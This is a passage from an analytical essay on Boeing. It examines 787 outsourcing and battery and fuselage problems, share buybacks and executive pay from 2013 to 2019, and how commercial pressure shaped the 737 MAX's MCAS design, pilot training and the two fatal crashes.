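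By January 2011 Boeing still hadn't disclosed what it had spent on the programme, and Peterson reported only that experts put the overrun at several billion dollars or more. But that month Jim Albaugh, who had taken over the airliner division in 2009, acknowledged that Boeing had spent more on the recovery than it would have cost to keep the key work in-house, according to the Los Angeles Times' *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing*. He also called Hart-Smith's paper "pretty prescient".

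### Was outsourcing the problem?

Boeing told Peterson that it had bought 65 percent of the 787's airframe from suppliers, a share comparable to the 777's. This weakens the case for blaming the delays on outsourcing alone. Stan Sorscher of the engineers' union agrees that the 777 was heavily outsourced. In *Market Discipline for the Boeing 787*, he argues that the difference was Boeing's heavy spending on the 777 to bring everyone involved into joint design and manufacturing teams, which could react quickly when something went wrong.

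Once suppliers were designing whole sections, Boeing had more coordination to do, but it hoped to develop the aircraft with half the engineers. This explains the 787's problems better than the percentage of work outsourced does, and cost-cutting is still the underlying cause.

Boeing itself attributed the problems to changing too much at once. McNerney said in November 2010 that the plan "may have been overly ambitious", combining new technology with new design methods and a larger role for suppliers abroad. Composites on this scale would probably have caused some delay even if Boeing had made every part itself. Other manufacturers have outsourced with better results. Kuhlmann, Reinhold and colleagues compared Embraer, Bombardier, Airbus and Boeing and found outcomes ranging from great success to severe delays and losses of quality.

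Many who blame outsourcing stood to lose from it. Peterson's factory witnesses were mostly union stewards, and the machinists' union around Seattle had shrunk from 42,000 members in 1990 to about 25,000. Rockwell Collins, which made the cockpit electronics, described close cooperation with Boeing and the other systems suppliers, but it had a $3.5 billion contract. Albaugh's admission is more useful than either account because he was running the division he criticised.

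### The battery failures of 2013

In January 2013, two battery incidents grounded every 787 for about three months. More than 100 of the plane's lithium-ion main batteries had already failed and gone back to their Japanese manufacturer, according to a source inside the programme whose account The Stranger took from The Seattle Times. All Nippon Airways, the largest operator of the 787, had replaced ten in the months before the grounding. It told Boeing, but it didn't have to tell regulators because nobody had classed the failures as a safety issue.

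Boeing proposed to put more insulation between the battery's cells, enclose the battery in a heavy box and improve smoke venting. Aboulafia (2013), in *February 2013 Letter*, objected that these changes would contain a fire without establishing its cause. Containment can still protect passengers, particularly if engineers can't rule out every way a cell might fail, but it doesn't explain why Boeing put the batteries into service.

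Some of Boeing's engineers blamed poor parts from subcontractors whose work the company barely saw. According to Daily Kos' *Seattle Times reports that Boeing Engineers blame outsourcing*, one engineer said that the 787 had about as many faults as the 777 had when new, but far more of them were electrical. This is a serious complaint about Boeing's oversight, but Hart-Smith hadn't predicted it. He worried mainly about structures and accepted that Boeing had to buy its electronics and other systems from specialists.

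### The gaps in the fuselage

Hart-Smith's second prediction was about the fuselage. Boeing assembles the 787's fuselage by joining large one-piece composite barrels end to end. In the early 2000s, Hart-Smith told senior engineers and executives that joining barrels from different suppliers would be extremely expensive, and he proposed long curved panels instead. Managers told him not to interfere, according to Gates's *Ex-Boeing engineer, sidelined after a 787 critique, defends troubled plane*. Airbus later chose panels for its A350.

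Two fuselage barrels never match perfectly. Mechanics pull them together by tightening temporary fasteners through a plate inside the join, but a gap can remain between the plate and the fuselage skin. Mechanics fill the gap, which may be no thicker than two sheets of paper, with a thin piece of material called a shim. If a shim is missing or the wrong size, the structure won't last as long and may eventually suffer damage.

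In June 2020 the FAA told Boeing it was preparing to order action over "multiple airframe unsafe conditions" in the 787. It also asked, "What was the justification for removing Quality Assurance from the various stages of assembly?" Boeing largely stopped deliveries for 22 months between 2020 and 2022 while it inspected and reworked about 120 aircraft. It put the cost at $6.3 billion.

In April 2024, Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer at Boeing, told a US Senate hearing that the company was "putting out defective airplanes". He said mechanics were using so much force to close gaps at the joins that they could damage the composite around the fasteners, and that the damage might spread until the structure failed. Boeing answered that the joins were safe. One test aircraft had gone through 165,000 simulated flights, against a design target of 40,000, and the company said it had found no fatigue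 in the composite structure of that aircraft or of the in-service 787s it had inspected.

Gates asked Hart-Smith to examine the data. Hart-Smith said the material would first show barely detectable damage when stretched by about 1,000 microstrains, or millionths of its length, and would break at 3,000. Forcing the sections together across a gap of 0.11 inches would produce about 1,000 microstrains. The largest gap Boeing found in a sample of 28 aircraft was 0.035 inches, which would produce about 320 if strain rises in proportion to the gap.

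Salehpour also cited a 0.09-inch gap from a 2013 test. Boeing said its engineers had created it on purpose, which Salehpour disputes, but even that gap would produce only about 820 microstrains. Hart-Smith concluded that the gaps were a financial disaster but "not a safety issue".

He had little reason to flatter Boeing, although he had worked for it as a consultant until 2015. His calculation applies mainly to the charge about excessive force and less to the one about missing shims. Salehpour replied that Boeing was failing to shim properly "the vast majority of the time". Salehpour's lawyers added that current engineers had seen the problem themselves, but none had publicly supported him when Gates wrote.

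Salehpour says he met hostility and retaliation when he raised his concerns. Hart-Smith believes him, saying, "They wouldn't listen to me either." Even if Salehpour's warning was mistaken, the two men's experiences are better evidence about Boeing's safety culture than the size of the gaps is.

The 787 is good evidence that Boeing lost control of some of its engineering and paid heavily for it, but weaker evidence that the company put passengers in danger. The FAA's letter and the battery failures show some hazards were real, but the 787 had carried passengers for more than 13 years before its first fatal accident.

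### The Air India crash

Air India flight 171, a 787-8 bound for London, crashed just after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground.

According to the preliminary report by India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, summarised in Republic World's *One Year On, Final Answers Elusive* (2026), the fuel switches for the two engines moved from "run" to "cutoff" within a second of each other, three seconds after lift-off. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he didn't. Both switches were back at "run" 14 seconds after the first movement, but the engines didn't regain enough power in time.

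The preliminary report did not establish why the switches moved. According to The Indian Express's *Air India crash probe still on* (2026), the two main theories are that a pilot moved them and that an electrical or other system failed. Many Indian pilots and a few Boeing whistleblowers favour the system-failure theory. *Air India Crash* (2026) reported that the Indian government told parliament in July 2026 that investigators had found nothing abnormal in the switches' locking mechanism but were still having the thrust control module examined in Seattle.

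On 30 November 2026 the Federation of Indian Pilots asked the bureau to look into a serious electrical failure on the same aircraft in January 2022. The federation said it was not suggesting that the failure had necessarily caused the crash, according to Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash*. The government had told India's Supreme Court on 18 November that the investigation was nearly complete, but it had set no date for the final report, according to Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026). Investigators have not attributed the crash to Boeing. Until they explain why the switches moved, the crash can't be used as evidence about how the company designed or built the 787.

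## The 737 re-engine decision and the buybacks of 2013 to 2019

Boeing was still struggling to deliver the first 787 when it had to decide what to do about the 737. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, its existing A320 narrow-body with new, more efficient engines. Boeing could re-engine the 737 in the same way or design a new aircraft from scratch. It had been studying an all-new replacement since 2005, according to an article on the crashes by William Lazonick and Mustafa Erdem Sakinç in The American Prospect.

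In July 2011 American Airlines ordered 260 narrow-bodies from Airbus, 130 of them A320neos. It told Boeing it would also buy 100 current 737s and 100 with new engines, a version Boeing had not yet announced. Southwest Airlines wanted an upgraded 737 too, because its pilots could then move between models without expensive retraining. Boeing announced the 737 MAX in August.

Richard Aboulafia put the cost of a new aircraft at about $10 billion and the cost of re-engining at about $3 billion. Boeing's managers had good reason to think a 737 replacement could easily cost far more than $10 billion, since the 787 ended up $25 billion over budget, according to Catchpole.

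Boeing's engineers were also busy. In 2011 the company delivered its first 787s and its first 747-8 freighters, according to its annual report, and won a contract to develop a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. Scott Hamilton thinks the 787 forced Boeing to re-engine the 737. He told Catchpole that the 787 had "destroyed their product strategy for the next several decades".

Even with plenty of money, Boeing might have chosen the MAX. Boeing had begun planning the 787 in 2003 and was only starting deliveries when it chose the MAX. A clean-sheet narrow-body that took as long would have arrived around 2019, and Airbus could have spent those years selling A320neos to Boeing's customers.

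### What Boeing paid out

By the end of 2012, airlines had ordered more than 2,500 MAXs, worth an estimated $140 billion in future revenue. Boeing resumed its buybacks in 2013. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Buybacks | Dividends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 2014 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| 2015 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 9.3 |
| 2016 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| 2017 | 9.2 | 3.4 | 12.6 |
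| 2018 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 12.9 |
| 2019, first quarter | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Total | 43.1 | 17.6 | 60.7 |

(The dividends for 2013 and 2014 are the amounts Boeing declared, which differ slightly from what it paid in those years. Lazonick and Sakinç put the dividend total at $17.4 billion.)

Boeing paid shareholders more than its free cash flow every year from 2014 to 2017. In 2015 its free cash flow was $6.9 billion (Boeing, 2016), and it paid out $9.3 billion. In 2016 free cash flow was $7.9 billion (Boeing, 2017), $1.9 billion less than the payouts. Boeing nonetheless described the payouts in that year's annual report as part of a "balanced cash deployment commitment". Free cash flow rose to $11.6 billion in 2017 (Boeing, 2018), still $1 billion short of the payouts. In 2018 it reached $13.6 billion (Boeing, 2019), which was more than Boeing paid out.

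From 2014 to 2018, Boeing paid out $52.8 billion, more than its free cash flow of $46.6 billion. Its cash and short-term investments fell from $15.3 billion at the end of 2013 to $8.6 billion at the end of 2018, according to African Aerospace's *Boeing reports record 2018 results and provides 2019 guidance*. Its debt rose from $9.6 billion to $13.8 billion, the figure given in Aviation and Defence Universe's *Boeing reports record 2018 results and provides 2019 guidance*. Boeing entered the MAX crisis with less cash and more debt than it had five years earlier, though some of that money went to acquisitions.

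Catchpole contrasts the buybacks with about $15 billion of research on commercial aircraft over six years. He gives a total of $15.7 billion, but his average of $2.47 billion a year implies $14.8 billion. Boeing spent $1.8 billion, $1.9 billion and $2.3 billion on this research in 2013, 2014 and 2015, according to its annual filing (Boeing, 2016), a total of $6 billion against $15.6 billion of buybacks. From 2016 to 2018 the whole company, including its defence business, spent $17.1 billion on research and capital projects (Boeing, 2019) and paid out more than twice as much to shareholders.

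Between 2013 and 2015, research spending on commercial aircraft rose by about 30 percent while buybacks more than doubled, so these figures don't show that buybacks simply displaced research. But in the filing, Boeing attributed the increases in research spending to the 777X, the 787-10 and the 737 MAX, all new versions of existing aircraft.

Dollars & Sense's *Boeing Hijacked by Shareholders and Execs!* (2021) calculates that Boeing devoted 23 percent of its cash spending to shareholders and 76 percent to new equipment in 1990, compared with 66 percent to shareholders and 9 percent to equipment in 2017. Boeing probably did shift its spending toward shareholders, but an aircraft manufacturer's spending on equipment depends heavily on whether it is preparing a new model, so two single years make a weak comparison. The article also gets the date of the first MAX crash wrong.

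### The pledge of 2016 and the authorisation of 2018

In 2016 Boeing committed to returning all of its free cash flow to shareholders, and Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive since 2015, pledged to double its profit margins to the mid-teens. These promises to investors made a new aircraft harder to justify, because its development costs would have reduced both free cash flow and profit margins.

Boeing's obvious candidate for a new aircraft was a jet that would carry around 250 passengers. The company had nothing to sell at that size, between the 737 and the 787, and Airbus was moving into that market. Catchpole writes that putting off the decision on whether to build the jet "became an annual tradition for Boeing leadership".

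Investors don't seem to have agreed on what they wanted. Ken Herbert, an analyst at Canaccord Genuity, told Catchpole that "Wall Street does not want to hear about new clean-sheet planes." But by May 2016 Boeing had spent $19 billion on buybacks in three years, and other analysts were already worried that this was too much. *Boeing's Buyback Spending Makes Some Analysts Jittery* (Ostrower, 2016) reports that they thought aircraft sales might be near their peak and doubted that Boeing would have enough cash for both future buybacks and research. Boeing's managers could have cited those doubts if they had wanted to slow the buybacks.

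Boeing came close to its margin goal in the last three months of 2018, when the airliner division's operating margin reached 15.6 percent. African Aerospace's report attributes this largely to higher 737 volume. The first 737 MAX crash happened in the same quarter, on 29 October.

On 17 December, seven weeks after the crash, Boeing's board raised the dividend by 20 percent and authorised $20 billion of buybacks. Greg Smith, the finance chief, cited "our confidence in the sustainable long-term outlook", according to Boeing (2018). The decision was routine, although it looks terrible and critics often mention it. The board had authorised $14 billion in December 2015, the same amount a year later and $18 billion in December 2017, when it also raised the dividend by 20 percent. Each authorisation replaced the last and limited what managers could spend, so Boeing never planned to spend their total.

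In December 2018, just after a brand-new aircraft had crashed and killed everyone on board, the directors authorized a slightly larger buyback than they had the previous December. The decision was arguably worrying because it was routine. Boeing bought $2.3 billion of its shares in the first quarter of 2019, apparently all before the second crash on 10 March. Its market value rose by $56.5 billion between the December announcement and 8 March. On 24 April, Boeing announced that it had suspended the buybacks.

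### How executives' pay depended on the share price

Muilenburg received $95.9 million from 2015 to 2018, though his salary never exceeded $1.7 million a year. Lazonick and Sakinç calculate that 51 percent of the total came from share options and stock awards. Another 34 percent came from bonuses tied to financial results, which were based on profitability at first and on a more complicated set of measures starting in 2017. His predecessor, James McNerney, received $242.5 million from 2005 to 2015, of which 39 percent was stock-based and 35 percent depended on profit. In 2014 Boeing also began tying a significant part of its top executives' long-term pay to how its total shareholder return (share-price gains plus dividends) compared with that of 24 similar companies.

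Boeing's own accounts show how buybacks can raise earnings per share even when profit falls. In 2015, its net profit fell by 5 percent, from $5,446 million to $5,176 million, but its earnings per share rose from $7.38 to $7.44 because it had bought back so many shares. Boeing's preferred "core" measure of earnings per share, which leaves out some pension costs, fell that year despite the buybacks.

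Lazonick and Sakinç say that Boeing used buybacks to give "manipulative boosts" to its share price, which rose 6.7-fold between January 2013 and March 2019. Boeing had about 756 million shares at the end of 2012 and bought back about 246 million in the next six years. Removing that many would raise earnings per remaining share by about 48 percent if profit stayed the same. Most of the rise in the share price must therefore have come from higher profits and from investors' growing enthusiasm for Boeing, including for the MAX.

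Executives had a strong personal reason to favour payouts to shareholders and an even stronger one to sell a lot of aircraft. The pay figures don't show which of these reasons affected any particular engineering decision.

### Could the money have bought a safer aircraft?

Lazonick and Sakinç argue that a clean-sheet aircraft would have avoided the problem that led to MCAS. The 737 sits low to the ground because Boeing designed it in the 1960s, when many airports lacked modern loading equipment. Boeing had to reposition the MAX's larger engines to make them fit, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added MCAS to counter this. It could have designed a new aircraft around the larger engines for about $7 billion more than re-engining, roughly what it spent on buybacks in an average year after 2013.

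They ask whether managers had in effect spent the money for a new aircraft on raising the share price, and call for further investigation. Later writers have been less careful. Mudede (2024), in *Seattle Times Admits Mudede Was Right About Boeing's Downfall*, quotes Dominic Gates as writing that Boeing gave shareholders $68 billion after 2010 "rather than investing in future all-new airplanes".

The timing seriously weakens the argument that buybacks led Boeing to re-engine the 737 rather than design a new aircraft. Boeing chose to re-engine in August 2011, and it bought back no shares in 2011 or 2012. Money it paid out in 2015 was not available to managers choosing between the two aircraft in 2011. If anything, the MAX contributed to the buybacks, since it brought in thousands of orders and the deposits helped pay for them.

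Lazonick and Sakinç give a partial answer by noting that Boeing had also spent $11.0 billion on buybacks and $4.8 billion on dividends from 2004 to 2008. On paper, the buybacks alone would have covered Aboulafia's $10 billion. But Boeing spent those years failing to manage one clean-sheet programme, the 787, and it is hard to believe that a second one at the same time would have gone well.

Boeing's finances only partly support the common defense of the 2011 decision, that the company was short of cash. At the end of that year it had $11.3 billion in cash and short-term investments and $12.4 billion of debt. Its operations had brought in $4.0 billion, and it had spent $1.7 billion on property, plant and equipment, leaving free cash flow of about $2.3 billion. Dividends took $1.3 billion of that. A $10 billion aircraft developed over eight years would have cost an average of $1.25 billion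 a year, slightly more than what remained. Boeing could have covered the difference by borrowing a little or drawing down its cash, but it could not comfortably have afforded another overrun like the 787's.

Boeing also didn't need a new aircraft to prevent these crashes. Every MAX already carried two sensors measuring the angle between the nose and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them. Comparing the two would have required different software and more testing, which would surely have cost a tiny fraction of $7 billion, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation for the omission. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told congressional investigators that when he approved a redesign of MCAS in 2016 he didn't know it relied on a single sensor, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. He therefore can't have accepted that weakness to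 save money.

A clean-sheet aircraft would not necessarily have been safer. It would also have had new systems, and these can fail, as the 787's batteries did.

The best reply is that payout targets shaped what Boeing did after 2011, even though buybacks can't explain the choice of the MAX itself. This reply is convincing for new aircraft. By 2016 the 787 was bringing in more cash than it used, so Boeing no longer had the excuse it had in 2011. Hamilton told Catchpole that if Boeing had returned only half of its free cash flow, it "could have funded an entire airplane program". Half of the free cash flow from 2016 to 2018 was about $16.5 billion, which was well above Aboulafia's estimate of the cost of a new aircraft and would have covered a fairly large overrun.

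But an aircraft launched in 2016 would not have entered service by 2018, so airlines would still have been flying the MAX. For the reply to explain the crashes, the targets must also have squeezed the MAX's own development budget or discouraged managers from spending time on problems that engineers had found. Evidence of either would have to come from inside the programme, not from cash-flow statements.

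Shareholder-value management may also have influenced the 2011 decision indirectly, through the 787. If Boeing outsourced so much of the 787 because its leaders didn't want to invest the company's own money, and the 787's troubles then ruled out another new aircraft, financial priorities contributed to the MAX regardless of the buybacks. This argument holds even though the buybacks of 2013 to 2019 came after the decision. People make it less often than the argument about the $43 billion spent on buybacks, perhaps because it is more complicated.

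### The case for buybacks

Defenders of buybacks argue that shareholders who sell to Boeing can invest the proceeds in other companies that have better uses for the money. If a firm has no project worth funding, keeping the cash may tempt its managers to fund bad ones. Harvard professors Jesse Fried and Charles Wang add that buyback totals overstate how much companies pay out, because companies also issue new shares, for instance to employees.

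That correction matters somewhat at Boeing. Hunt (2019), in *When Was I Radicalized?*, estimates that $5.4 billion of the $25.2 billion Boeing spent on buybacks from 2016 to 2018 merely offset shares it had issued as pay. The rest, about four-fifths, reduced the number of shares. Hunt, who writes an investment newsletter, regards the offsetting buybacks as self-enrichment by managers, so he draws the opposite conclusion from a similar observation.

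Buybacks are harder to defend at a company with a gap in its product range than at a mature business with little left to invest in, which should probably return its cash. The Financial Times (2019) reported that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had spent about $800 billion on their own shares in a year, and said Boeing might seem "an odd candidate". Boeing had an ageing narrow-body and nothing to offer in the middle of the market.

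In *Pontifications*, a self-described contrarian column for his firm's news site, Hamilton (2023) defends Boeing's buybacks as an investment. Boeing bought 252.9 million shares for $43.5 billion from 2013 to 2019. (This total is slightly higher than the table's because Hamilton counts $2.7 billion of buybacks in 2019.) At the April 2023 price of about $208, those shares would have been worth $52.6 billion, a gain of $9.1 billion. Boeing also put $3 billion of stock into its pension fund in late 2020, when it badly needed to save cash. Hamilton concludes that the programme "has not been a disaster" and suggests that Boeing sell the shares to pay off most of its debt.

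The arithmetic is right, but it makes the buybacks look better than they were. A gain of 21 percent over four to ten years is poor, as the column partly acknowledges, and all of it came from the early purchases. Boeing paid an average of about $345 a share in 2018 and $391 in 2019, so by April 2023 the purchases of those two years had lost about $4.8 billion combined. Companies tend to have the most cash to spend when business is going well, which is also when their shares are expensive.

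Repurchased shares are a poor reserve. Selling them to new investors for cash, unlike selling shares in another firm, reduces every existing shareholder's portion of the company. The company will also probably want to sell in a crisis, when the price is low. Boeing's shares fell as low as $143 in November 2020.

### The debt after 2019

With the MAX grounded, Boeing reported that its operations used $2.4 billion of cash in 2019. In January 2020, Catchpole wrote that the company was reportedly thinking of borrowing to pay dividends while cutting research. Then the pandemic stopped most air travel, and Boeing reported that its operations used another $18.4 billion in 2020.

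Boeing borrowed to get through these years, and its debt rose from $13.8 billion at the end of 2018 to $57.5 billion at the end of 2022. The $43.7 billion increase is almost exactly what it had spent on buybacks, but the buybacks didn't necessarily cause all of it. Boeing would have lost money in those years anyway, and it borrowed partly to hold more cash in an emergency. Few shareholders would have let it keep $43 billion in the bank for a decade. But if it had kept even a third of the money, it could have borrowed about $14 billion less.

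Boeing's interest and other debt costs came to $7.3 billion from 2020 to 2022, according to Hamilton's column. That is slightly more than the $7 billion the company had supposedly saved in 2011 by not building a new aircraft.

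## How commercial pressure reached the 737 MAX flight controls

The best evidence from inside the MAX programme is in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), for which investigators collected about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen interviews. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, so its conclusions deserve some caution. The report also quotes Boeing's own emails and meeting minutes, which are much harder to dismiss. They clearly connect money to the training of MAX pilots, but a connection to the design of MCAS itself is harder to find.

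### How MCAS worked

The MAX's larger engines sit higher and farther forward than those on its predecessor, the 737 NG. When the aircraft flies with its nose well up, the engine housings produce lift ahead of the centre of gravity, which tilts the nose up further. The pilot then needs less force on the control column to keep raising the nose as the wing approaches a stall. Certification rules require that force to increase.

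MCAS made up for this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail. Pilots normally adjust its angle, or "trim" the aircraft, with a switch on the column so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling. MCAS used the same motor. It tilted the stabilizer's front edge up, which raised the tail and pushed the nose down. In the version that airlines flew, it worked like this:

1. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, the flight computer read one of the two angle-of-attack sensors.
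2. If the reading was too high, the computer moved the stabilizer for up to about nine seconds.
3. If the pilot pressed the trim switch, MCAS stopped and the pilot could reverse the movement.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS could start again if the reading was still too high.

Lowering the nose ends a real stall warning, but a broken sensor may keep giving the same false reading whatever the aircraft does, so the cycle could continue until the crew cut power to the motor.

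Boeing originally intended MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. A small movement of the tail has a large effect at that speed, so Boeing limited each activation to 0.6 degrees. That version also acted only if a second kind of sensor detected a high g-force, according to The New York Times' *Boeing Built Deadly Assumptions Into 737 Max* (2019). Flight tests then showed that the MAX needed help near a low-speed stall too. Air flowing slowly over the tail exerts less force, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the g-force condition, because a slow stall doesn't produce a high g-force. Two uncorrected activations could now move the stabilizer close to its nose-down limit, and one faulty sensor could trigger them.

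Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief engineer, approved the redesign in March 2016. Boeing did not then repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

Boeing relied on pilots to handle a false activation of MCAS. It assumed they would treat it as a "runaway stabilizer", a known emergency in which the trim motor won't stop, and turn off the motor with two cutout switches. Federal guidance assumed they would respond within four seconds. But in November 2012, more than three years before Boeing gave MCAS its greater power, one of the company's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic".

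One pilot's slow response is weak evidence about pilots in general, but it was a good reason to test more of them. Boeing included the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or their pilots about the result, and Boeing said it had not been required to share those documents with the FAA.

### The two flights

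On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew flew a MAX from Denpasar to Jakarta with a faulty, newly installed sensor. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. But the captain left this out of the maintenance log, and the next day's crew, on flight 610, didn't know about it. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

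Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, lasted less than half as long. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report (2019) gives the sequence from the flight recorders, in local time:

- 8:38: The aircraft leaves Addis Ababa. Within seconds its left sensor reads 74.5 degrees while the right one reads about 15. The captain's control column starts shaking to warn of a stall, and keeps shaking almost until the end.
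- 8:39: The captain turns on the autopilot at about 1,000 feet. The crew retracts the flaps, and after about half a minute the autopilot disconnects. MCAS can now act.
- 8:40: MCAS moves the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees in nine seconds. The crew reverses a little of this. Five seconds later MCAS activates again. The pilots trim the nose back up, though not all the way, and the first officer calls for the cutout switches. A third MCAS command has no effect because the motor has no power.
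- 8:41: The first officer tries to trim by hand, using a wheel beside his seat, and says it isn't working. The engines are still close to take-off thrust, and the high speed puts so much force on the tail that the wheel is very hard to turn.
- 8:42: The crew asks to return to the airport.
- 8:43: The recorder shows two short inputs from the electric trim switch, so the crew has apparently turned the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS activates for the fourth time. The nose drops to 40 degrees below the horizon, and the recording ends within half a minute.

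All 157 people on board died. The crew had found the right switches within about a minute of the first activation, but by then the tail was badly out of position and they could not move it back by hand.

### The goal of avoiding simulators

The FAA has five levels of training, A to E, for pilots moving from one version of an aircraft to another. Level A, the lowest, requires only printed material. Boeing wanted the MAX to need no more than Level B, which pilots can complete on a computer. Teal told the House committee that this was a "design objective" of the programme.

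In December 2011 Boeing agreed in its contract with Southwest Airlines to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for 737 NG pilots to fly it. By January 2017 Southwest had ordered 200 of the aircraft and had options on another 191, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The contract documents the incentive, but the rebate's influence on anyone designing MCAS is an inference. The rebate was also a small part of the incentive. Airline orders for the MAX averaged about $56 million each by the end of 2012, so it was worth less than 2 percent of the price. Boeing was probably more concerned that other airlines also wanted to avoid simulator training. In February 2015 its chief technical pilot warned that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers, because there were too few simulators.

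The clearest documentary evidence is a record of a June 2013 meeting. Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim, because presenting it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". A separate record of the plan mentions increased cost. A Boeing employee with delegated authority to act for the FAA agreed to the plan. The participants wrote down the commercial motive themselves. But they were deciding how to describe the software, and the minutes don't show that they made it more dangerous to save money.

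On 30 March 2016, hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials who approved the request did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the removal with the redesign. Boeing's motive is inferred rather than documented, though the 2013 minutes make a commercial one likely. After the first crash, Boeing maintained that its reason for leaving MCAS out was still "valid" and that the system did not affect the knowledge or skills pilots needed.

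Boeing announced in July 2014 that 737 NG pilots would not need a simulator course to fly the MAX. The FAA provisionally approved this two years later and estimated that the computer course would take about two hours. When foreign airlines asked about simulator training, Mark Forkner, by then the chief technical pilot, argued against it and persuaded one of them to drop the idea. In December 2017 he wrote to a colleague, "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$."

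Even after the Lion Air crash, Boeing recommended Level A training for the revised MCAS, a lower level than it had originally proposed for the MAX. The FAA warned on 1 March 2019, nine days before Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, that the changes might not qualify for Level A.

It is less certain that a simulator requirement would have prevented the crashes. For the training to help, pilots would have had to practise with a false MCAS activation and all the alarms a bad sensor sets off, a combination Boeing hadn't tested in a simulator before certification. A course on ordinary handling differences might have taught them nothing useful. Telling pilots that MCAS existed would have been cheaper and probably more helpful.

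### The features and tests Boeing went without

In 2013 a Boeing engineer suggested giving the MAX synthetic airspeed, a computed speed that the aircraft can compare with its measured speed. The 787 already had it. Managers rejected the idea because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. The rejection and the reasons for it are documented, but its effect on the crashes is an inference. Synthetic airspeed could have helped a crew recognise bad data, though it would not have stopped MCAS unless Boeing had connected the two.

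Boeing also persuaded the FAA to exempt the MAX from rules that would have required a modern crew-alerting system, which shows pilots what has failed and helps them decide what to deal with first. New aircraft designs had commonly included one since 1982. Boeing argued that adding one to the 737 was impractical and too expensive. The crews in both crashes faced several alarms at once, and such a system might have made the alarms less confusing.

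Two other missing warnings are weaker evidence. In 2012 Boeing developed early ideas for an indicator that would tell pilots when MCAS had failed to activate, but never installed it. In the crashes, MCAS activated when it shouldn't have, which is the opposite failure.

The MAX was supposed to come standard with an alert for when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software mistake kept it from working on more than 80 percent of the aircraft. Boeing blamed its supplier, though it had tested the software itself in 2015 without noticing the mistake. It found the problem in August 2017, planned to wait until 2020 to fix it, and had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert by the time of the Lion Air crash. Boeing was wrong to keep this from airlines, but attributing the original mistake to a financial motive would be speculation.

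In 2012 Boeing saved money by cutting 2,000 hours from the MAX's avionics regression testing, which checks that changes to the electronics have not broken something that used to work. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours in an engineering simulator. The financialization explanation predicts cuts like these, though Boeing made them a year before it resumed buybacks. The claim that they contributed to the crashes is an inference, and Boeing could not have tested the 2016 version of MCAS in 2012.

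Schedule pressure is also well documented. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, which Leverkuhn called an "excitement generator", though he acknowledged that it also reminded staff of the schedule. Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options after the first flight in 2016 to thank him for keeping to the schedule. The award tied a MAX manager's pay to both the share price and the timetable, but it doesn't explain why he approved MCAS. Besides not knowing about the single sensor, he said he hadn't known that the software could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had responded so slowly. He had relied on the engineers, none of whom reported to him, though he also said that "all of them worked for me".

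Some of those engineers came close to finding the fatal flaw. In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight, another engineer asked whether MCAS activating repeatedly was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he didn't think so, except that the pilot could "fight the MCAS input" and over time end up with the aircraft badly out of trim. That is very nearly what happened in both crashes. He didn't mention money or deadlines in his reply. He may have been in a hurry, he may have known that a change would be unwelcome, or he may have made an honest mistake about what pilots would do. The link between commercial pressure and the single sensor is the most important one for the financialization explanation, but it is still an inference.

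### Pressure on the authorised representatives

In November 2016 Boeing reported the results of an internal survey of its authorised representatives. Of those who answered, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee.

The survey is good evidence that many of these employees felt pressure during the busiest part of the MAX's certification. But the percentages cover only those who answered, and employees may have been more likely to answer if they had a grievance, or less likely if they were afraid. The figures also don't show whether the pressure concerned the MAX, or whether it came from profit targets, deadlines or an ordinary dispute with a manager. In November 2018 the FAA opened a compliance action against Boeing over undue pressure on its representatives, for reasons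 unrelated to the Lion Air crash.

At least four representatives knew about the 10-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The committee acknowledged that not every such omission broke the FAA's rules, so a representative could follow the rules and still leave the agency without information it needed.

### What the accident investigators concluded

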